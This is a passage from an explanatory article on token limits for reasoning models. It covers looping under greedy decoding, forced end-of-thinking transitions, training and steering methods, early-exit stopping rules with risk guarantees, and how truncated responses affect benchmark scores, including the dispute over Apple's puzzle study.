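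Suppose a model has begun to repeat a 200-token passage and gives each repeated token a probability of 99.5%. With random sampling, its chance of copying the whole passage once more is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of doing so three times in a row is about 5%. With greedy decoding, it copies the passage every time, because the repeated token is always the most probable.

These numbers are invented, and real loops may be harder to leave because each repetition can make the next one more likely. A model that leaves a loop may also fall back into it. Still, greedy decoding removes one way to leave a loop.

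Greedy decoding also differs from the random sampling that Qwen recommends for thinking, so the study's three Qwen3 models ran outside their recommended settings. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of choosing tokens might change how long models reason and how often they loop. The 94% figure is best read as a result for greedy decoding, and the overflow rates might also be lower with sampling.

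Greedy decoding can't fully explain why models get stuck, because all seven models used it and Qwen3-32B almost never overflowed on several of the benchmarks where smaller models did. Training, model size and task difficulty also affect whether a model gets stuck.

### Forced transitions that end a loop

The same study tested whether forced transitions helped. The researchers set thinking budgets from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. After a forced transition, the model could use the rest of its 32,000 tokens for the answer.

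NVIDIA's programming model solved almost 20 percentage points more of the tasks at its best thinking budget than with no limit on its thinking. Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B also improved, and the two larger Qwen3 models at least matched their usual results. NVIDIA's general reasoning model did best when it skipped thinking. These results come from running the programs, so badly formed code would have counted as a failure.

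Forced answers may still be worse than natural ones despite the improvement. An overflowed response contains no program and always fails, so even a mediocre forced answer raises the average. Twist and colleagues also picked the best budget after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose one in advance might gain less.

The token savings were large for models that overflowed often. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged about 15,000 output tokens without a budget and 7,900 with its best budget. Its average number of tokens per correct solution fell from about 300,000 to 61,000.

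Prompting the models to think less worked less reliably. One prompt told them to consider a few aspects of the program, such as its inputs and edge cases, instead of reasoning step by step. It cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points. Every prompt the researchers tried made NVIDIA's general reasoning model overflow more often.

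### Scores that rise with a budget

NVIDIA found similar improvements in models that work with images and video as well as text. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) compares thinking budgets of 2,000 to 12,000 tokens with unrestricted thinking up to a total of 16,384 tokens. On several tasks, the right budget made the model more accurate than unrestricted thinking did. These included some tasks where unrestricted thinking was less accurate than no thinking.

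*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) repeats the comparison on a later model, using a single budget of 13,000 tokens. The model could generate up to 1,024 more tokens before the software forced it to answer. The total limit was again 16,384 tokens in both cases.

| Test | Score without a thinking budget | Score with a thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista-Mini (maths with images) | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 54.5 | 56.8 |
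| CharXiv (questions about charts) | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| RefCOCO (finding objects in images) | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 67.5 | 70.3 |

On a sixth test, DocVQA, the two scores were only 0.1 points apart.

NVIDIA suggests two reasons for the gains. The budget may cut off malformed reasoning that has fallen into a loop, which NVIDIA associates with tasks unlike those in training. It may also stop the model from reasoning too long about simple problems. The scores can't show how much each one contributes.

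The budget also reserved at least 2,000 tokens for the answer, so some of the gain could come from responses that would otherwise have overflowed, whether or not they contained a loop. Forcing the transition would do little harm to those responses.

These results also come from model families that NVIDIA had prepared for thinking budgets. A model without that preparation might benefit less from truncation, because more of its forced answers could be malformed.

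### Does the closing phrase change the answer?

Qwen3's closing sentence mentions limited time, which could affect the content of the model's answer as well as its format. For example, the model might give the first answer it reached. Kou and colleagues tested this by ending Qwen3-8B's thinking either with the sentence and the marker or with the marker alone.

Their questions were about everyday meaning. If a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", most people infer that not all of them do, though logically the sentence would still be true if they all did. People also often take "or" to mean "one or the other, but not both". The researchers tested whether the model would make these inferences and compared the results with those obtained with thinking turned off.

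| Thinking budget | Closing text | Change for "some" (points) | Change for "or" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Sentence and marker | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 | Sentence and marker | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 | Sentence and marker | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| 1,024 | Marker alone | −24.4 | −34.3 |
| None | Natural stop | −28.2 | −36.4 |

At 1,024 tokens, the two closing texts gave results within about three points of each other, so the mention of time made little difference.

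The wording used to end thinking may matter more when thinking is cut off very early. With the sentence, 128 tokens of thinking raised the everyday reading of "some" by 37.2 points. In another test, Kou and colleagues used the marker alone, and 128 tokens raised that reading by 16.2 points compared with an empty thinking block. The two tests used different sets of test sentences, so the wording may not explain the difference.

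Qwen's closing sentence seems to have little effect when there is no reasoning before it. *ThinkJev* tested Qwen3.5-27B on 8,359 multiple-choice decisions with no reasoning in the thinking block. The model answered 61.8% correctly when the block contained only the closing sentence and 62.2% when the block was empty.

### When the cut changes the judgement

When thinking stopped mattered much more than the closing phrase. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B made the everyday inference about "some" more often when thinking stopped at 128 tokens and less often when it stopped at 1,024.

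Kou and colleagues saw the same shift within individual pieces of reasoning. In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's attempts at the "some" questions, at least one early cut produced the everyday reading, while the finished reasoning led to the literal one. With up to eight cuts per attempt, some of these reversals may be due to chance. But the average share of everyday readings also fell, from 52.0% after 128 tokens to 1.1% at the end.

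A truncated response can therefore be well-formed but express a different judgement from the one the model would have reached without the cutoff. This doesn't make the output degenerate, and the earlier judgement may even suit the user better. For example, if someone reports that "some of the tests failed", an assistant that thinks they might all have failed has probably misunderstood.

Kou and colleagues tried to exploit this by taking the model's answer after 128 tokens for questions about "some" and "or". On a question set where the everyday reading of these words counted as correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5%. They describe the method as exploratory and tested it on only two closely related models.

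### Confidence after a cut

An interrupted model could also be overconfident in an answer it hasn't properly worked out. *ThinkJev* measured this using the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Raw probabilities from language models are often too high. A standard correction divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. The researchers used separate questions with known answers to find the best temperature for each length of thinking.

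For Qwen3.5-27B, the temperature rose from 1.61 with no thinking to 4.07 after the full reasoning. For example, if a question has two options whose raw scores differ by 4, the model's uncorrected confidence is 98%. A temperature of 1.61 lowers it to 92%, and 4.07 lowers it to 73%.

As the model thought longer, its accuracy rose from 61.8% with no thinking to 82.7% after the full reasoning, but its raw confidence rose faster, so it became more overconfident. In this test, cutting the reasoning short made the answers less accurate but did not make the model more overconfident. The temperature also rose for the study's other three models, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B and the later Qwen3.8-27B.

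With a separate temperature for each cut, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed between 1.7 and 3.6 percentage points. A program that acts on a model's confidence should therefore adjust its correction to the length of thinking. A correction suited to the full reasoning would make an early answer seem too uncertain, and one suited to an early answer would leave the final answer overconfident.

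These measurements cover the probabilities behind an answer letter, so they don't show whether a model would tell a user that it had run out of time to check its answer.

### Unsupported answers and refusals

A forced answer can also be well-formed but unsupported by the reasoning before it. NVIDIA's training method could encourage this. It pairs shortened reasoning with an answer that another model wrote after finishing its thinking, so the answer may depend on steps that were removed. The model might learn to fill in those steps correctly, or to state a result without deriving it. Counting end-of-thinking markers doesn't show which of these it learned.

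An example from Kou and colleagues shows why it is hard to judge whether the reasoning supports a forced answer. They asked a model whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The model concluded in its reasoning that the answer would be yes, then began to reconsider, and was cut off just after writing that maybe the answer was no. It then answered yes, which agrees with most of the reasoning but not with the last sentence. A fair test would need human readers, or another model, to compare many forced answers with the reasoning before them.

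Refusals are also easy to miss in these experiments. In Twist and colleagues' tests, a model that declined to write a program would fail just like one that wrote a faulty program. In Kou and colleagues' test, a refusal would count as an invalid answer. *ThinkJev* reads probabilities for a fixed list of letters, so the model cannot refuse.

### Evidence from closed models

Kou and colleagues also tested seven models through APIs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing only the thinking setting, such as the effort level or token budget. GPT-5 was 20.6 points less likely to infer "not all" from "some" at high effort than at minimal effort, which resembles the change in Qwen3. But a model set to low effort may finish its reasoning sooner, so the result is weak evidence of how it would respond to a marker in the middle of its reasoning.

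Wang and colleagues' test of forced answers included larger models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7 Plus. None of the seven models came from Anthropic or Google, and the only one from OpenAI was the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

The results from small open-weight models may not carry over to the leading closed ones. A closed model's developer may train it on truncated reasoning, as NVIDIA does, which would make the faults less likely. The developer may also rely on the model to finish within its limit and never insert a marker.

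## How can a model be made to answer well within a limit?

Developers have three main alternatives to cutting off a model's thinking abruptly. They can train the model to work within a limit, steer its thinking towards an ending, or stop it early when a signal suggests that its answer has settled. In tests on open-weight models, all three have given better answers than simply forcing the model to answer after a similar amount of thinking. The advantage of stopping early is often small, though, because using one well-chosen thinking budget for every question can save as many tokens.

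### Separate budgets for thinking and answer

Elastic Reasoning, a method from Salesforce AI Research, gives the thinking block and the answer separate token budgets (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*). When thinking reaches its budget, the software ends it, and the model still has its full budget for the answer. IRIS protects the answer in a similar way with a separate answering pass, but Elastic Reasoning also trains the model under these separate budgets.

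In Elastic Reasoning's version of GRPO, when an attempt runs out of thinking tokens, the software ends the thinking and the model writes a solution, so the attempt can still earn a reward for a correct answer. Xu and colleagues report that the trained models also handle budgets they weren't trained on.

The model card for *Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares two of its models, whose names begin with E1, with other maths models of the same size. Each cell gives accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

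| Model | Tightest limit | Loosest limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5.2% (1,488) | 22.7% (3,700) | 41.0% (10,050) |
| E1-Math-1.5B | 13.5% (1,340) | 27.9% (3,377) | 35.0% (6,825) |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 1.0% (1,534) | 14.0% (4,023) | 68.3% (13,803) |
| E1-Math-7B | 16.9% (1,381) | 32.9% (3,742) | 69.6% (11,768) |

Both E1 models did much better under a limit. Without one, the smaller model scored 6 points below DeepScaleR, although the card lists accuracy as maintained or improved. *Budget Internalization* warns that a model can come to treat its training budget as a hard limit. The smaller model's loss is consistent with that, but the larger model shows no such loss. Training also doesn't make up for the reasoning that a limit cuts out. With about 3,700 tokens, E1-Math-7B reached less than half the accuracy it had without a limit.

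The cost is a round of reinforcement learning, which Xu and colleagues describe as significantly cheaper than the training that competing methods need.

### Reminders of the remaining budget

Open-weight models in 2025 mostly ignored token limits stated in a prompt. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the limit and then inserts special control tokens into the response to remind the model of it. The reminders come after each eighth of the budget, so a model with a budget of 2,000 tokens gets one every 250. Anthropic's advisory budgets also use a running countdown, but it covers a whole task.

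The model first has to learn what the reminders mean. Wen and colleagues fine-tune it on 41,000 solutions, giving each one a budget equal to its length rounded up to the next multiple of 50. The solution nearly always ends slightly before the budget does, so the model learns to stop when it has finished instead of padding the text. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that gives correctness a weight of 0.7, format 0.15 and length 0.15:

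length reward = 1 − γ × ((budget − length) ÷ budget)², with a minimum of 0

The penalty γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a response of 1,900 tokens gets almost the full length reward, one of 2,200 gets 0.84 and one of 2,500 gets 0. A response of 400 tokens gets only 0.36, even if that was enough to answer the question. The formula therefore rewards responses for being close to the budget, which gives the model a small incentive to write more than necessary on easy questions.

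Training starts with budgets of 6,000 tokens, moves down to 2,000 and ends with a mixture of budgets. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on MATH-500.

| Stage of training | Responses that finish within 2,000 tokens | Accuracy with 2,000 tokens | Accuracy with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After budgets of 6,000 | 47.0% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| After budgets down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
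| After mixed budgets | 79.8% | 81.6% | 87.4% |

At the end, one response in five still exceeded the smallest budget. In those cases, the software forced a transition to the answer and allowed 50 more tokens for it.

Across MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2% more accurate than the original models, which also had to answer when they reached the budget. It made little difference on the harder 2024 AIME, where the small BudgetThinker model scored 16.3% with 2,000 tokens, compared with 14.8% for the original, and both scored 28.9% with 10,000. A version trained without the reminders did worse, so they contributed to the gains. A reminder every 50 tokens worked less well than one every 250.

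Fine-tuning alone can also teach a model to meet a stated length. In *CtrlCoT*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote worked solutions at several levels of detail, removed inessential words and labelled each version with its length. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode and normally scored 71.2% on MATH-500 with about 575 tokens of reasoning. At the mildest setting, the trained model scored 68.8% with 429 tokens, while simple truncation, in which software cuts the reasoning off, scored 61.2% with 518.

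### Steering the model towards an ending

Budget guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its choice of words instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, train a small second model, the predictor, to read the main model's activations and estimate how much more thinking would follow each possible next token. The software then calculates a score for each token:

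score = the model's probability for the token × the chance of finishing within the budget after it

The method rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, then picks the next token using the resulting probabilities. Suppose 300 tokens remain, and the model would begin its next paragraph with "Wait" 60% of the time and "So" 40% of the time. If the predictor gives a 10% chance of finishing in time after "Wait" and 60% after "So", the scores are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. After rescaling, "Wait" has a probability of 20% and "So" has 80%. With 5,000 tokens left, both chances of finishing would be close to 100%, and the model's original probabilities would barely change.

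The software makes this adjustment only at the start of a paragraph, where the model's next step is usually least certain. The adjustment increased the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.6%.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem about the asymptotes of 2x ÷ (x² − 5x − 14). With a budget of 300 tokens, the model factored the denominator, added up the values and finished after 260. With a budget of 600, it used 602, including a second check of the result and several remarks such as "Hmm". It reached the right answer, 5, both times.

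The next table compares budget guidance with an abrupt forced transition for Qwen3-8B. Average thinking tokens are in brackets.

| Problems | Full thinking | Forced transition | Budget guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% (4,613) | 90.2% (2,545) | 93.0% (2,062) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% (13,660) | 43.3% (4,010) | 50.0% (3,981) |
| AMC 2022 and 2023 | 91.6% (8,740) | 77.1% (3,807) | 80.7% (3,869) |
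| OlympiadBench (maths) | 71.7% (9,424) | 61.6% (3,712) | 65.6% (3,639) |

Guidance also scored higher on all four sets with two R1-Distill models. The AIME gain here is only two problems, with one attempt at each, so the consistent improvement is stronger evidence than any single gain.

The abrupt method may also have done worse because it left the model no room to finish its calculation. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a geometry problem with a 1,000-token budget, the software cut the reasoning off in the middle of a number and then added the beginning of a sentence stating the final answer. A forced transition that let the model do some working in its answer might have performed better.

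Guidance doesn't guarantee the model will stop in time. At each budget Li and colleagues tested on MATH-500, up to 25% of responses exceeded the limit, so a developer with a firm limit still needs a forced transition for those. Each model also needs its own predictor. Training one took 15 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors for the smaller models and 35 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues trained the predictor only on maths, but it also helped on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 49.0% with guidance, compared with 39.9% with forced transitions and 49.1% with full thinking.

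### Signals that an answer has settled

With early exit, the software interrupts the model at several points and prompts it for a provisional answer, using a copy of the reasoning as in *ThinkJev*. Early-exit methods differ mainly in how they decide that the answer is final.

EntroCut measures entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one:

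entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible tokens)

*EntroCut* (Yan, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses entropy to decide when a model should stop thinking. The entropy is 0.69 when the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and 0.13 when one has a probability of 97% and the other 3%. The software checks it whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", which usually follows a completed passage of reasoning. It adds the end-of-thinking marker and "So the final answer is", then averages the entropy of the next few tokens. Thinking ends if the average is at or below a threshold, which for most tests was 0.15 for a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 0.225 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

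On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 25.4% to 23.8%, while its average length dropped from 15,099 tokens to 7,912. The larger model's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 38.1%, and it used a third fewer tokens. The checks added only about 120 tokens per problem.

Yan and colleagues let the model keep working in its answer after an early exit from thinking. When they made the larger model answer immediately instead, its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. Replacing the entropy signal with a fixed thinking length lowered that model's accuracy by only 1.1 points, at almost the same token count.

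Certainty-Guided Reasoning stops the model's reasoning when the lowest probability of any token in its provisional answer reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, Nogueira and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 46.6% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 47.7% at the full budget, and saved an average of 1,063 tokens per question. At 0.96, it saved 1,760 tokens and scored 44.7%. Checking every 1,000 tokens takes little compute here because an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, and each check generates at most four tokens.

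A system can use the same signal to decide when to withhold an answer. Nogueira and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and no answer as 0. With a threshold of 0.99, Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score on the 30 problems rose from 14.3 to 17.3. The R1-Distill model reached 6.9 after 11,000 tokens but fell to −0.8 by 31,000, as it gave more wrong answers with high confidence.

A third signal is agreement between provisional answers. The software ends the reasoning when the model has given the same answer at several checks in a row. This signal needs only the text of the answers, whereas entropy and certainty need token probabilities.

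### One question with two thresholds

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, recorded Qwen3-32B's provisional answers to a simple question: if Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, how old will Allen be in 10 years? Allen is 99 now, so the correct answer is 109. The table pairs the model's recorded answers with invented certainty values.

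| Thinking tokens | Provisional answer | Same answer in a row | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 99 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 112 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 384 | 119 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 109 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 768 | 109 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 109 | 3 | 0.99 |

With a certainty threshold of 0.90, the software stops at 128 tokens and returns 99, Allen's current age. This is too early, because the model would have corrected itself. With a threshold of 0.95, the software continues to 768 tokens and returns the correct answer, 109. That takes 796 tokens including the checks, about a quarter fewer than the 1,065 the model needs to finish and answer.

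Stopping when answers agree has the same problem. A rule that waits for two matching answers also stops at 128 tokens and gets the question wrong. Waiting for three gives the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens, by which point the checks have used up nearly all of the saving. A fixed budget of 512 tokens would have given the right answer after 517 tokens, although a budget of 256 would have returned 112.

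### A guarantee on lost answers

No threshold prevents every premature stop, so Dong and colleagues limit how often the model stops too early. They define risk as the share of all questions that the model would answer correctly after full reasoning but gets wrong when stopped early. A stopping rule can't lower accuracy by more than this share.

Their procedure uses a statistical method called Learn-then-Test:

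1. The developer collects questions with known answers, lets the model finish each one and records its provisional answers along the way.
2. The software lists possible rules from the most cautious to the most aggressive, such as fixed budgets from long to short.
3. For each rule in turn, it counts the lost questions and calculates how likely so few losses would be if the true risk were 5%. If that chance is 5% or less, the rule passes.
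4. It stops at the first rule that fails and uses the cheapest of those that passed, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

With 250 questions, a rule passes if it loses six, because the probability of losing six or fewer would be only 3.1% if the risk were 5%. It fails if it loses seven, even though that is just 2.8% of the questions, because the probability of losing seven or fewer would be 6.5%. The margin allows for luck in the choice of questions. It is also why the procedure needs at least 59 questions. With 58, a rule with a 5% risk would still have a 5.1% chance of losing none.

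With 95% confidence, the chosen rule will lose at most 5% of questions in the long run. This guarantee doesn't cover individual questions or the mistakes the model makes after full reasoning, and it holds only if later questions come from the same mix as the test questions.

Dong and colleagues checked this last condition by moving rules from one set of questions to another. The risk exceeded the target in 18 of 44 moves, for both fixed budgets and learned rules. A fixed budget chosen for Qwen3-8B on grade-school maths lost 22.6% of the questions when used on MATH-500. Repeating the test on the new questions brought the average risk back below 5% in every case.

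A developer wouldn't notice such a failure in ordinary use, because the software keeps the model from producing the answer that would reveal the loss. To detect it, the developer has to let the model also reason to the end on a sample of questions with known answers.

### When a learned rule beats a fixed budget

Most studies of early exit compare it with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues compare it with a fixed budget that meets the same 5% risk limit, which is a harder test. Their learned rule, LearnStop, checks at up to 14 points whether to stop. At each point, a simple statistical model uses eight measurements to estimate the probability that stopping is safe. These include the confidence and stability of the provisional answers, the tokens used so far and the frequency of words such as "wait".

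Across 15 combinations of model and question set, LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% of tokens, compared with 20.5% for the fixed budget. In individual combinations, either method could save far more than the other, as the results for Qwen3-32B show.

| Questions | Tokens saved by a fixed budget | Tokens saved by LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 18.3% | 28.7% |
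| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% |

A learned stopping rule such as LearnStop helps when some answers settle much later than others. On GPQA Diamond, for one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually got right, the answer settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget has to be long enough for most of those questions, so it saves few tokens on the rest. LearnStop can stop the reasoning earlier when an answer settles sooner.

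A fixed budget has an advantage over LearnStop on questions that the model would get wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on these questions can't lose a correct answer, and they made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro, depending on the model. LearnStop keeps reasoning on many of them because the provisional answers never look settled. GPQA Diamond has about as many such questions, but the fixed budget can't be short there because some answers come late in the reasoning.

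Dong and colleagues also tested rules based on a single signal: confidence, entropy, sudden rises in confidence, or agreement. They chose among the four with the same procedure, and the chosen rule saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, its threshold must be very strict to keep the risk below 5%, so the rule stops few questions early. The signals were versions tested under one common set-up, so the comparison doesn't rank EntroCut or other published systems.

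The better choice also depends on how much risk the developer accepts. It changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%.

Provisional answers can be expensive too if the software has to send the reasoning back through an API, because the developer pays for that text as input at every check. If the software can branch from the model's stored state instead, each answer adds only a few tokens. The table gives the savings for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with these charges included.

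| How the software gets a provisional answer | Fixed budget | LearnStop with 14 checks |
|---|---|---|
| It branches from the stored state | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| It resends the text at a cached price | 32.6% | 44.5% |
| It resends the text at the full input price | 23.6% | 0% |

Fewer checks use less computation but give the software fewer chances to stop. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend testing a fixed budget first and adding a learned rule only if it saves more on the developer's own questions. When the procedure chose between the two, its result was within 4 points of the better option, except on a set with only 99 test questions.

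The token savings also shortened waiting times. On MMLU-Pro, one in ten of Qwen3-8B's responses took longer than 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 48 seconds with a fixed budget, which cuts short only the long responses.

Retraining a model can save more tokens than a fixed budget or a stopping rule on the subject it was trained for. AdaptThink, which was trained on maths to skip unnecessary thinking, used 56.3% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the R1-Distill model it came from, with no loss of accuracy. The best stopping rule for the original model saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved less than a fixed budget (19.6% against 28.5%) and lost correct answers on 9.5% of the questions, nearly twice the loss allowed for the stopping rules.

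### What users of closed models can apply

Each method needs a kind of access that the provider of a closed model may not give.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Elastic Reasoning, BudgetThinker, CtrlCoT | The model's weights, to train it |
| Budget guidance | The model's activations and control over its next-token probabilities |
| EntroCut, Certainty-Guided Reasoning, LearnStop | The thinking text, the probabilities of the answer tokens and a way to interrupt and resume thinking |
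| Agreement between answers | The thinking text and a way to interrupt and resume thinking |
| Fixed thinking budget | A way to end thinking at a chosen length |

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't receive the raw thinking text, so they can't use even the agreement rule. The providers could run any of these methods on their own servers.

A customer could still use Dong and colleagues' test to choose an effort level, because the test needs only final answers. The customer would run a set of questions with known answers at every level, then count each lower level's losses, meaning the questions it gets wrong and the highest level gets right. They would work down from the top, trying each level only if the one above it had passed the 5% test. Two runs at the same level can also disagree, so chance would add some losses, which would make the test stricter without weakening its guarantee.

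## What does a test score mean when some responses hit the limit?

How testers score responses that reached a limit before giving an answer can change a test score by tens of points. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, finishes 60 within the output cap and gets 50 of those right. The score is 50% if the tester counts the 40 unfinished responses as wrong, but 83% (50 out of 60) if the tester excludes them.

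Counting the responses that hit the limit as wrong shows what a user would get with the same cap. It can understate what the model could do with more room, because some of the 40 might have ended in a correct answer. Dropping them tends to overstate it, because the 60 tasks the model finished are probably easier than the full set. With no cap, the score could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the 40 the model would have solved.

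The scoring rule can also change which model scores higher. If a second model finishes 95 of the 100 tasks and gets 57 right, it leads the first by 7 points (57% to 50%) when unfinished responses count as wrong, but trails by 23 points (60% to 83%) when the tester drops them.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a public dispute over limits and ability with their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

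| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
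| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking mode. These models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On small puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat the thinking models. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The thinking models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as they neared the size at which they failed, although most were far below the token cap. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models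 had a fundamental limit in their reasoning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharp divide over the study. Some readers took it as proof that the models don't reason at all, while others blamed the tests. The press coverage the paper cites includes a Guardian column by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, about AI systems that fail at puzzles a child can do.

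### Did the answers fit within the cap?

The best-known objection came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
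| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

At 13 disks, the list alone exceeds 64,000 tokens, so a model would fail however well it reasoned. A model might also run out of room at 12 disks, because the prompt told it to write out the complete list whenever it explored a solution in its thinking, and two copies of a 12-disk list wouldn't fit.

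The cap doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, because 64,000 tokens could hold that list 25 times. Lawsen argued in a first draft that it did, assuming that a model would rewrite the whole list at every step. That would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the reported collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't rewrite the list each time, and in the corrected version Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the cap.

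Lawsen now argues that the models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have. The evidence is an output someone else posted on Twitter, in which a model stopped partway through a solution "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but a model that only cut its answer short would have left a list of legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

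Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models have probably seen this standard exercise in training, so the result shows that they can produce the method. Apple's test required them to carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues defend that choice, arguing that a program would reveal little about whether a model can follow the steps itself.

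### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's other objection invalidates part of the study. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the original tests included such cases and scored every response to them as a failure.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They say their main finding still holds because most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

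Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original study's zeros for large puzzles did not reflect the models' ability.

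### The same puzzle in short steps

A tester can rule out the output cap as the cause of a failure by asking for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this for the Tower of Hanoi, with ten attempts at each size. Each request continued from where the previous one ended, so no single response had to be long. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble with four or more disks, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

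Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time through a tool and see the new position after each move. This didn't prevent or delay the collapse either. A later study of nine puzzles, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), also describes a sharp collapse and lists GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among its models.

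Mistakes add up even when requests are short, because one wrong move spoils the solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost zero with ten. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed version of this explanation. They found that constant, independent errors didn't fit real results well. In their account, small errors build up in the calculation that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable values: r, which reflects the size of the errors, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If q is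 2, it simplifies to:

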